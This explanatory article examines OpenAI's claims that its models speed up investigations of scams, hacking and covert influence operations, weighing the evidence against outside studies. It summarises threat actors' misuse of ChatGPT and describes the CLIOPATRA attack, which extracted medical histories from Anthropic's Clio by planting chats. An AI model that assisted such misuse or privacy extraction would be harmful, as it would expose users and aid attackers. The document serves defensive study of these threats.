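# OpenAI's use of its own AI models to investigate malicious use

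## What has OpenAI said about using its models to investigate misuse?

OpenAI employs investigators who look for people using its AI models to run scams, break into computers, or spread propaganda under false names. They ban these users' accounts, share what they learn with other companies, and sometimes publish the case. Since 2024, OpenAI has said that its own models do part of this work and have cut the time some of it takes from days to minutes. This claim is relevant to a wider dispute about whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. The view that it does is called the asymmetry argument.

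### The team and its reports

The investigators belong to OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, or I2. The host of a company event in October 2025 described them as analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine OpenAI technology with traditional investigative methods (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2025). Other OpenAI teams use their findings to write usage policies and build safeguards. The best-known member is Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator, who joined in February 2024 after tracking influence operations for about a decade, most recently at Meta. By June, according to a profile in the Sun Journal, he was briefing security officials in Washington, who had printed out his report and tabbed the key findings.

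Much of the team's vocabulary comes from computer security. A threat actor is a person or group using a service for harmful ends, such as a scam ring or a state hacking unit. A case starts from a lead, which is either an outside tip or something the company detected itself. Investigators examine prompts (what a user types into a model) and completions (what the model returns). They use clustering to group similar accounts or messages and examine them together. They also attempt attribution, which means judging who is behind an activity and stating how confident they are.

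OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts that the company named "Peer Review". OpenAI judged that the cluster likely originated in China, partly because the operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and kept mainland Chinese business hours. They were using ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would report on protests in the West to Chinese security services. The tool's code mostly referred to a version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had ever used the tool.

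*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns of behavior across many exchanges.

OpenAI publishes threat reports on misuse that it has found and stopped. The first appeared in February 2024, and by October 2025 the company had reported more than 40 networks. Much of the reporting covers covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network that produced 220 comments attacking a Pakistani activist. The TikTok video it was promoting showed 199 comments in all. The reports also regularly cover scams. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ring,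 very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men and had ChatGPT draft daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the sum the ring hoped to extract at the end. Other cases include hacking, surveillance, and fake job applicants whose methods match known North Korean schemes.

### 2024: from whole investigations to single steps

*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published on May 30, 2024, contains OpenAI's first claim that AI tools sped up its investigations. OpenAI had stopped five covert influence operations in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one run by a commercial company in Israel. It wrote that it had built its own AI-powered tools for detection and analysis, and that the five investigations "took days, rather than weeks or months, thanks to our tooling."

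The claim is about how long entire investigations took, and it covers every case in the report. OpenAI did not say what it counted as the start and end of an investigation, or which earlier investigations had taken weeks or months. The company had published its first threat report only that February, so the comparison may be with its investigators' experience at previous employers, or with an estimate of how long the same work would have taken by hand.

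Besides its AI tools, OpenAI credited information from other companies and years of analysis by outside researchers, who had already exposed some of these operations. Investigators who recognize an old operation can start from earlier findings, and researchers had known of the Chinese network, Spamouflage, since 2019 and of one of the Russian ones, Doppelganger, since 2022.

OpenAI included its claim about the speed of its investigations in a list of trends that favor defenders, after remarking that public debate had mostly concerned attackers. So from the start, it presented that speed as evidence of a broader shift in defenders' favor, not just of its own team's efficiency.

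OpenAI published the best-known version of this account on October 9, 2024, in *Influence and cyber operations*. By then, it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. It had kept building new tools since May, which had allowed it to "compress some analytical steps from days to minutes," though the process "still requires intensive human judgment and expertise throughout the cycle."

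OpenAI's later statement describes a much larger speedup than the one in May, but for a much smaller part of the work. The two statements are compatible, but neither implies the other. Suppose an investigation used to take twenty working days, ten of them spent on steps that now take minutes. It would still take about ten days, making it only twice as fast. To cut the total to four days, the faster steps would need to have taken up sixteen of the original twenty. OpenAI referred only to "some analytical steps" and did not say what share of an investigation they had taken up.

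OpenAI also did not list the steps. It came closest in its account of SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, where security staff used ChatGPT to analyze, categorize, translate and summarize the group's exchanges with the model. OpenAI wrote that this let them draw insights "rapidly" from large datasets, but did not say how long the work took.

Nimmo repeated the new wording to reporters the same week. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* quotes Nimmo as saying that the tools had cut some analytical steps "from days down to minutes", and adding that some recently disrupted operations "were discovered thanks to our use of AI." The second claim differs from the first because a tool that discovers operations may find some that nobody would have looked for, rather than only getting investigators to the same result sooner.

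Nimmo did not name the operations in his quoted remarks. Several of the cases OpenAI published that week began with outside information. A "credible source" told the company about SweetSpecter, and another tip led it to CyberAv3ngers, a suspected Iranian group that was asking ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment. OpenAI found a third set of accounts, linked to an Iranian influence operation, by following up a Microsoft report. These cases are consistent with Nimmo's remarks, since he said "some", but they show that AI was one of several sources of leads.

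### 2025: from speed to capacity

In its February 2025 threat report, OpenAI changed how it described its tools. It attributed its results to "combining traditional investigative techniques with our own AI-powered tools" and said that it had greatly expanded its investigative capabilities over the year. The executive summary emphasized the range of abuse that the team could now handle, from scams to attempted surveillance, and gave no figure for speed.

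The summary also has a more political tone than OpenAI's 2024 descriptions of the tools, which presented them mainly as a way to work faster. In the summary, OpenAI presented its "AI-powered investigative capabilities" as a way to protect "democratic AI" against authoritarian regimes, and tied them to the policy proposals it had published in January.

In a report four months later, OpenAI called AI a "force multiplier for our expert investigative teams", using a military term for anything that lets the same number of people achieve more. The company wrote that AI had helped it detect, disrupt and expose social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), espionage, fraudulent job-seeking, influence operations and scams in the three months since its previous report. The report has ten case studies, four of them about activity that likely originated in China.

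OpenAI did not say how large the multiplier is. To treat ten cases in three months as a measure of output, a reader would need to know how many people worked on them, how many cases went unpublished, and how many the same people would have managed without the tools. The wording does make the division of labor clearer than it was in May 2024, because it mentions the experts and presents AI as adding to what they can do.

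At the October 2025 event, CNN journalist Jim Sciutto suggested to Nimmo that AI was also largely a force multiplier for attackers, who were using it to do what they already did, only faster. Nimmo largely agreed, calling the change "evolution rather than revolution" and saying that threat actors fit AI into their existing routines. In the half-hour conversation that OpenAI published, Nimmo talked at length about how investigators spot fakes but gave no figure for how much AI had sped up their work.

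The executive summary of the October 2025 report has no such figure either. OpenAI did estimate defensive use by the public, saying that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. The company also promised to keep building tools for defenders "not just within AI labs, but across society as a whole."

### Nimmo's hundredfold figure

Nimmo gave the most precise number in an interview with EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against disinformation. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake republished the interview without a date. In it, Nimmo refers to the scam findings of "our October threat report", which fits the October 2025 report, and says that OpenAI has been publishing such reports for "nearly two years", which suggests a date no later than about February 2026.

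When asked how AI helps, Nimmo told EUvsDisinfo that he had to be careful with specifics. Earlier in his career, he had spent hours going through social media accounts by hand, counting types of post and noting language and behavior. He said the same analysis now goes "roughly 100 times faster", and that people always check the results.

At that rate, an hour's work takes 36 seconds. Nimmo is comparing this with a particular task he used to do by hand, which may well have been before he joined OpenAI. That task involved accounts on social media, where an operation distributes its material, not accounts on ChatGPT. An investigator at OpenAI has to study both kinds of account, and much else.

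The table lists this figure with the two from 2024. The 2024 figures are rough multiples converted from phrases, based on an eight-hour day, a five-day week, and equal numbers of each unit (one week compared with one day, one day with one minute).

| Date | Who said it | What became faster | Stated change | Rough multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Whole investigations | Weeks or months to days | 5 to 20 |
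| October 2024 | OpenAI; Nimmo, to Axios | Some analytical steps | Days to minutes | 480 |
| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Nimmo, to EUvsDisinfo | Analysis of social media accounts | Hours by hand to a hundredth of the time | 100 |

The first two multiples are imprecise because "days" could mean two or nine. If two days were cut to twenty minutes, the factor would be about 50. The multiples go from 5 to 480 and then to 100, but they do not form a trend because each row times a different task against a different baseline. The large multiples are for parts of an investigation. Only the smallest is for a whole investigation, and OpenAI reported it once, about five cases, in May 2024.

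### The reports of 2026

The executive summary of OpenAI's February 25, 2026 report contains no new figures, although the company's models had improved a great deal over the preceding year. It also does not mention OpenAI's own AI tools for investigators, which the summaries of October 2024, February 2025 and June 2025 all mentioned. It discusses what the threat actors were doing, including a Chinese campaign of "cyber special operations" that appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

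OpenAI's June 10 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China, one of which was stirring up anger about data centers' electricity use. The report does not mention AI speeding up the team's work.

The case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, much as several of the 2024 cases had begun with outside tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes a sham think tank that accounts in Russia were promoting. It briefly mentions the tools again, describing OpenAI's mission as including tools that enable the company to "detect, investigate, disrupt and expose" covert influence operations. It does not say how much time the tools save or what part they played in this case. Investigators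 checked 36 of the think tank's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

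## What do the models do in an investigation?

OpenAI has described models searching for leads, reading and sorting conversations, and researching suspects. It has said much less about whether the models help match text to public posts, ban accounts or share findings with other companies.

### The SweetSpecter case

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), a case study from the company's October threat report, describes how OpenAI used ChatGPT in one investigation. In May 2024, an outside source told OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, was sending phishing emails to some OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and attached a file named "some problems.zip". Anyone who opened the shortcut inside would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages, while a program called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background. The program would have allowed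 the group to run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy data.

OpenAI's security staff contacted the employees they believed the group had targeted, and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. Staff then examined the campaign's internet infrastructure and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. The people behind these accounts had asked how to find versions of Log4j, a common software component, that contained a well-known flaw. They had also asked for help exploiting a car manufacturer's systems, and for attachment names that would not get an email blocked.

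In the case study, OpenAI describes using its models only to "analyze, categorize, translate, and summarize" these exchanges. The tip and the assessment that the accounts likely belonged to SweetSpecter both came from outside OpenAI. OpenAI does not mention a model helping to find the accounts, and an ordinary database search can find accounts that share an internet address.

OpenAI expected that more advanced models would also let it reverse engineer the malicious attachments, which means working out what a finished program does. Two of its investigators described their tools in June 2026 but did not say whether this had happened.

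### Searching for leads

Those two investigators were Nimmo and Albert Zhang, who works on threat actors in China. They spoke at an event that OpenAI (2026) posted online. Much of what they said about their tools concerned agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Both use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Nimmo said that investigators once had to know exactly what to look for, such as a particular phrase, image or meme. If they searched for anything that looked a bit like Spamouflage, about 99% of the results would be false positives. Now they can give an agent a rough description to search for, and other agents remove the false positives from its findings. Nimmo said this had made the team "orders of magnitude better" at detection, but did not say how anyone had measured that.

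While Zhang sleeps, his agent goes through OpenAI's data and flags networks that look high-risk or match a known type of threat actor. He said he has about five potential cases to review when he arrives in the morning. He did not say whether the agent reads whole conversations, summaries, or only accounts that another system has flagged.

Nimmo also gives Codex analysis that may take it a couple of hours, and works on a different investigation in the meantime. This would save time even if Codex were no faster than a person, because the two pieces of work get done at once.

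### Reading and sorting conversations

Once investigators have a set of accounts, they may face many prompts and completions in languages they do not read. Some of this material reveals an operation's plans. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the network stirring up anger about data centers had used ChatGPT to edit its work reports. One report explained how the operators planned to build lifelike Facebook personas, keep backup accounts, and stop the platform from noticing that the accounts were coordinated.

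OpenAI has said that its models translated, categorized and summarized material in at least one investigation, that of SweetSpecter. It is less clear whether models also help group accounts. The company's threat reports often refer to a "cluster" of accounts without explaining how investigators formed it. The term may mean that the accounts shared infrastructure, as SweetSpecter's did, or that their users asked for similar things. Models could help find similar requests, but that is an inference.

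For comparison, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published a method for clustering and summarizing conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
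3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest group center, recalculates the centers, and repeats.
4. A model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and summary.
5. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands.

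Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

Grouping conversations can expose abuse that no single conversation reveals. In one case, Clio produced a large group of conversations in which many accounts were used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were part of a coordinated effort to abuse the service, and removed them.

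In tests by Tamkin and colleagues, reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Clio's descriptions and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. The main errors were in long conversations on several topics, where Clio sometimes left out some of the user's requests. The researchers also generated about 19,500 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio sorted 94% of them into the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful or unethical topics, with 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which probably also made the artificial conversations worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

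The 84% figure is more relevant to investigators of abuse, but it measures only how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not how many threat actors it would find. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so a careful hacker with one account might never stand out. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio normally has four privacy safeguards. The model leaves private details out of its descriptions of conversations, and again out of its summaries of groups. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. These safeguards can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial conversations they targeted.

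For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid, because an investigator may be looking for a small group of accounts and needs to know which ones to ban. Nimmo and Zhang did not say what privacy limits apply to OpenAI's agents.

### Matching text to public posts

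OpenAI's records show that someone asked for a tweet, but not whether anyone posted it, so investigators look for the text elsewhere. At OpenAI's June event, Nimmo described a Russian operation whose operator had asked ChatGPT for a batch of tweets about Ukraine. Investigators found six of them on X, all posted within about half a day. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reproduces an image from OpenAI's February 2026 report that shows six matching tweets from six different accounts. Nimmo said the most successful tweet in the batch, from an account with 800,000 followers, had 155,000 views, and the least successful, from an account with 800 followers, had 57.

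OpenAI has not said whether it uses models to match the text that operators generate with the posts they publish. An ordinary search for the exact words can find text that was posted unchanged, but operators sometimes edit it first. In a 2024 hoax case, OpenAI found that one post contained an insult that its model had not written. A scam network in the October 2025 report removed em dashes, which OpenAI took as a sign that the scammers knew people associate the dashes with AI. A model that compares meanings could probably still match many edited posts to their originals.

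Investigators can also find that a suspicious account did not use OpenAI's models. In June 2026, OpenAI described a set of X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Investigators linked the accounts to a network that had used ChatGPT, because they repeatedly shared the network's posts and because accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours.

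### Working out who is responsible

To attribute malicious use, investigators combine many weak clues. The investigators at OpenAI's event mentioned the language of the prompts, the user's time zone, the topics, and what users tell the model about themselves. They said they use agents to go through these clues.

Zhang also uses Codex for background research. When the data center case pointed to a private Chinese technology company, he gave Codex the company's name and had it search Chinese-language sources and write a report in English. He said this kind of research might once have required an outside expert or consultancy. Investigators had already identified the company as a suspect, so Codex had a narrower task than deciding who was behind the operation.

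Some clues come from outside ChatGPT. The Russian operators in the August 2026 case told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. But the website of the think tank they were promoting, which they had not written with ChatGPT, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that the text was probably a machine translation. OpenAI did not say whether a person or a model noticed the phrase.

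Sometimes the clues are not enough to identify the operators. In October 2025, OpenAI described a group of Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with what the security company Trellix had reported about a hacking campaign. The overlap was consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make that attribution independently. It also could not establish which institution the operators of one of the June 2026 clusters worked for, although they used the vocabulary of China's public security system and one called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated online commenters.

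### Why people still check the results

Many requests could be either legitimate or malicious. Nimmo gave the example of someone who asks ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a political candidate and posts it under their own name, which is fine. Someone linked to Chinese law enforcement might make almost the same request but post the tweet from a fake American account. The deception happens outside ChatGPT, so the two conversations could look nearly identical.

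People who work for an influence operation may still be innocent. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a fake research center, apparently under Russian control, recruited people in Latin America. OpenAI concluded that these employees seemed not to know whom they were working for and did their research in good faith.

Threat actors are also rare among a service's users, so even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 accounts belong to threat actors, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 threat actors and 9,999 ordinary users, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,100 flagged accounts would be real cases. If a person spent ten minutes on each flagged account, the review would take about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks.

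This is why Nimmo's additional agents could make such a difference. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what would happen if a second filter with the same error rates checked everything the first flagged.

| Stage | Threat actors | Ordinary users | Share that are threat actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After one filter | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After two filters | 90 | 100 | 47% |

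Reviewing the remaining 190 accounts would take about four working days. But more than half of them would belong to innocent people, and the filters would have missed ten threat actors. The estimate also depends on the second filter making its mistakes independently of the first, which is optimistic. Two models that read the same conversation could easily misjudge it for the same reason, for example because a security student's questions look like a hacker's.

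Real filters make such mistakes. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for résumé advice, ordinary programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic said it did not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone.

OpenAI's investigators said they try to disprove their own suspicions, for instance by asking whether a suspect could just be someone commenting on their own country's politics. They present the evidence to colleagues, who check it, and they need internal approval before acting. Sometimes they realize halfway through that nothing is wrong and drop the case.

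In these descriptions of its work, OpenAI does not give the real numbers that would replace the made-up ones above: how many accounts its agents scan, how many threat actors they miss, how many innocent users they flag, and how often a reviewer overrules them. It also keeps its detection methods vague. When an audience member asked which detection models the team could describe publicly, the team listed general signals and said that investigators have to be careful. That caution is reasonable, since a threat actor who knew the exact signals could avoid them, but publishing error rates would reveal much less.

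### Banning and sharing

Once a case is approved, OpenAI bans the accounts and often shares indicators, such as web domains, with other companies. It has not described its models doing either. They could presumably help draft the material it sends to partners.

A ban can disrupt an operation's activity on other platforms. In June 2024, OpenAI banned a network it called "A2Z", which was using the company's models to write profiles and replies for about 150 accounts on X and Facebook. The accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting, though some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models.

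Sharing information with other companies can also produce new leads. In late 2024, OpenAI banned a network of romance scammers in Cambodia and passed information about it to Meta. According to Nimmo, Meta's investigators took down far more than OpenAI had sent them and shared their own indicators in return, which OpenAI used to find more scam centers.

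## How strong is the evidence that investigations are faster?

OpenAI's claims about speed are plausible, but the company has published very little that outsiders could use to check them. A proper test would time the same tasks with and without the tools, over a known set of cases, and count the mistakes in both conditions. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind, run for Microsoft. Participants did four security tasks, including summarizing an incident and analyzing a script, and only half had access to Microsoft's AI assistant.

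OpenAI has published counts of the operations it disrupted, but it has not said how long any particular step took before and after it had its AI tools, or how often the tools are wrong. The closest it has come to timing a named case is with Zero Zeno, the Israeli company in the May 2024 report. OpenAI wrote that it disrupted the company's comments about India's elections less than 24 hours after they began. That is fast, but OpenAI did not say whether investigators were already watching the company, or how long a similar case would have taken without AI.

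Tobias Peyerl, OpenAI's head of strategic intelligence and analysis, described the tools in a talk the company posted in July, *Building the Future of AI* (OpenAI, 2026). He said that his team uses embeddings and clustering to find related material, much as Anthropic does with Clio. The team is also building groups of agents that take roles such as director, editor and verifier and can draft a report overnight. According to Peyerl, such systems speed up investigations and find things that investigators had never thought of, but he gave no figures for how long investigations take.

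He also gave no error rates, but he said hallucinations, false statements a model makes up, were "quite a big problem" when the team's engineers started, two to two and a half years earlier. That was around the time of OpenAI's first claim about speed. The team now has its systems show how confident the model is in a result, and relies on newer models to hallucinate less. Showing confidence helps only if it matches accuracy, so that results the model is 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time. Peyerl did not say whether anyone had checked this.

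### How much faster could a whole investigation be?

If AI makes four days of a ten-day investigation 100 times faster, 6.04 days remain, and the investigation is only 1.66 times as fast.

If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a ten-day investigation, and the last column adds a day for people to check the models' output.

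| Days of work that become 100 times faster | Days left | Overall speedup | Speedup with one day of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.04 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 100 | 9.1 |

Faster models would barely change the first row, because the other six days would remain.

OpenAI's May 2024 claim about whole investigations implies a speedup of roughly 5 to 20 times. If AI makes the steps it helps with 100 times faster, those steps would have to account for between 81% and 96% of the original work, not counting any time spent on checking. That could be true of a case that consists mostly of reading and translating thousands of messages. It seems less likely for a case with long discussions about attribution, or one where investigators have to wait for another company to reply.

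OpenAI may also have meant elapsed time rather than hours of work. An agent that works overnight can finish a case days sooner without saving the investigator nearly as much work.

### Did AI find the cases?

Nimmo told Axios in October 2024 that AI had led to the discovery of some recent operations. The report OpenAI published that week gives the origin of each of its 11 case studies.

| Case | Activity | How it came to light | Reach |
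|---|---|---|---|
| SweetSpecter | Hacking | Outside tip | Not rated |
| CyberAv3ngers | Research on industrial equipment | Outside tip | Not rated |
| STORM-0817 | Android malware | Outside tip | Not rated |
| Russian "troll" hoax | Fake ChatGPT error message | Public reporting | 3 |
| Stop News | Websites posing as news outlets | Meta's threat report | 3 |
| STORM-2035 | Articles and comments, some on the US election | Public reporting, including Microsoft's | 2 |
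| Rwanda | Election tweets | Clemson University research | 2 |
| A2Z | Political comments, many praising Azerbaijan | Internal investigation | 2 |
| Bet Bot | Gambling spam | Internal investigation | 2 |
| Corrupt Comment | Attacks on Alexei Navalny's foundation | Internal investigation | 1 |
| Tort Report | Complaints about Vietnamese independent media | Internal investigation | 1 |

Seven of the 11 cases started with outsiders. In one, the security company Proofpoint confirmed to CyberScoop that it had contacted OpenAI about SweetSpecter's emails (*OpenAI says it has disrupted 20-plus foreign influence networks in past year*).

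Nimmo was probably referring to the other four, but "internal investigation" doesn't necessarily mean that AI found them. An investigator might have had a hunch, or a simple alarm might have gone off. Three of the four operations used OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model automatically, and a flood of similar requests can stand out without a language model to read them. However, *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*, Zakrzewski's Washington Post profile from that month, describes Nimmo starting the day with reports of suspicious activity that his automated tools had collected overnight.

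The four cases OpenAI found itself were rated 1 or 2 for reach, while the four rated cases that came from outside were rated 2 or 3. This is slight evidence in OpenAI's favor. Perhaps it can catch operations early, while outsiders notice them only once they have spread. But OpenAI chose these cases as "a sample" from more than 20, to show the variety of abuse, so this pattern and the share of internal detections may not hold for the rest.

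Investigators can also have a lot left to discover after receiving an outside lead. Microsoft had reported some of STORM-2035's websites, and OpenAI then found that the same people were writing comments for more than a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. If AI helped to find those accounts, some of the discovery can be credited to AI, even though the case began elsewhere.

Faster analysis does not help much with activity that OpenAI cannot see. Nimmo told Axios that investigators get "just a glimpse" of what threat actors do when they spread their work across several companies' models (*Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). The operators of one group of Chinese-language accounts, for example, used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

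### Are the findings right?

Other organizations have confirmed parts of several cases. After OpenAI shared what it knew about STORM-2035, Meta linked the Instagram account to an Iranian campaign it had already taken down. (OpenAI's report dates that campaign to 2021 in one place and its disruption to December 2022 in another.) Meta also investigated the Cambodian romance scammers OpenAI had reported to it and, according to OpenAI, concluded that they appeared to be working from a "newly stood up scam compound". In a case with possible links to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses hosting unknown programs and submitted them to an online scanning service. Several security companies' products now detect the programs.

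The sham think tank in OpenAI's August 2026 report is called the International Burke Institute. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute's website also named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Meta reviewed OpenAI's information and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. It said the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic sites.

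The institute disputes the account. In an unsigned statement, it attacked Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings but did not address UNICEF's denial. Brandt's evidence strongly suggests that the institute misrepresented who worked with it. Brandt relies on OpenAI for the claim that the operators were in Russia.

These confirmations are good evidence that OpenAI's investigators find real operations. They are much weaker evidence about error rates, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and probably leaves out the doubtful ones. A threat report would not include a user who lost an account by mistake or a scam ring that nobody noticed. The confirmations are also not evidence of speed, because Meta's findings about the scam compound would be just as true if OpenAI had taken a year to find the scammers.

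### What do skeptics say?

Zakrzewski reported in 2024 that Nimmo was one of "only a handful" of people working full-time on threat investigations at OpenAI, and that Meta and other large technology companies had far larger teams. Some of Nimmo's peers worried that the company might be playing down how much its products helped threat actors. "He works for a corporation," said Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University. "He has certain incentives to downplay the impact."

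Linvill was talking about the harm threat actors do, but a similar worry applies to the claims about speed. OpenAI sells the models its investigators praise, including Codex, and is the only source for how much time they save. This doesn't make the claims false, but it is a good reason to want measurements.

Nimmo responded to scrutiny of the team's size by telling Zakrzewski that the real revolution was being able to scale up investigative analysis. This is a reasonable reply, since a few people with good tools might do the work of many, and more than 20 disrupted operations in under a year is a lot for a handful of investigators. But a small team could also be missing a lot, and readers can't tell which is happening from the number of published cases. In 2026, Peyerl was still describing a "tiny, small team", although it included engineers, psychologists, and former law enforcement officers.

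### What have studies of other analysts found?

The closest measurements come from security operations centers, where analysts sort through alerts about possible attacks. Their work is like that of OpenAI's investigators in some ways, since most alerts are harmless and someone has to collect evidence before deciding. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials of AI assistants found people were 22% to 26% faster overall, though experts were about 26% slower on one incident-response task. Other research found that incidents took about 30% less time to resolve.

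For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security center for 14 months and built an agent that looks up evidence and drafts a report. They found that analysts spent much of their time copying values between systems and only a small part of it on judgment. Amdahl's law allows a large speedup for such work, but the agent saved its heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case, which makes them at most twice as fast. The estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand.

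Part of the reason may be the time it takes to check an agent's work. At first, the agent reported its findings as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup. Analysts used it on only three cases in the first four weeks. After it began attaching screenshots of the original sources, they became much more willing to use it.

The analysts trusted the agent's evidence more than its conclusions. Over 108 cases, they kept at least some of its text in 91% but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In most of the disagreements, the agent called an alert uncertain and the analysts closed it as harmless, often because they knew what was normal on a campus network. In seven cases, the agent called something malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six open to either verdict.

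OpenAI's investigators may well gain more from AI than these studies suggest. The university ran small models on its own hardware, while OpenAI has some of the best models and can run thousands of agents. Its investigators also read large amounts of foreign-language text, which models can translate far faster than people. So the speedups of twofold or less in these studies do not refute Nimmo's figure of a 100-fold speedup for one task, but they are a reason to doubt that a whole investigation speeds up nearly as much.

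The largest gain comes from a trial in which AI helped mainly by deciding which emails people did not have to read. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group worked without AI, a second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

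Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming they read only the emails it flagged and let it close the rest. Working this way accounts for about 83% of the gain. When they went through all 25 emails, they took 50.5 seconds per email, compared with 56.9 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

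This fits what Nimmo and Zhang have said about using agents to remove false positives. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious. Threat actors are probably a much smaller share of ChatGPT's users, so a good filter could save OpenAI even more time. But nobody would then look at most of what the filter removed.

Bono also planted some false verdicts to test what happens when the agent is wrong. When it called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of the control group. When it called a harmless email malicious, 54% agreed, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided, a difference that could be chance. The agent did not clearly make false accusations more likely, but analysts still accepted about half of them. It could therefore matter a good deal whether OpenAI's reviewers see the model's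 verdict before they reach their own.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) found similar worries in interviews with 25 people who work in security operations. They had traditionally worried about false alarms, but as they delegated more to language models, they worried more about missing attacks by relying on the models too much.

Speed and accuracy can also improve together. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) found that security analysts using AI were faster and more accurate, although it ran the study with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI tool for this work. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a test with 14 financial regulators, some of whom received AI-generated evidence about companies that might be exaggerating their use of AI. Those regulators finished their reviews 43% faster and caught 28 percentage points more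 of the real cases, with no significant change in false alarms. But in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), AI helped financial analysts publish sooner, while their forecasts became less accurate.

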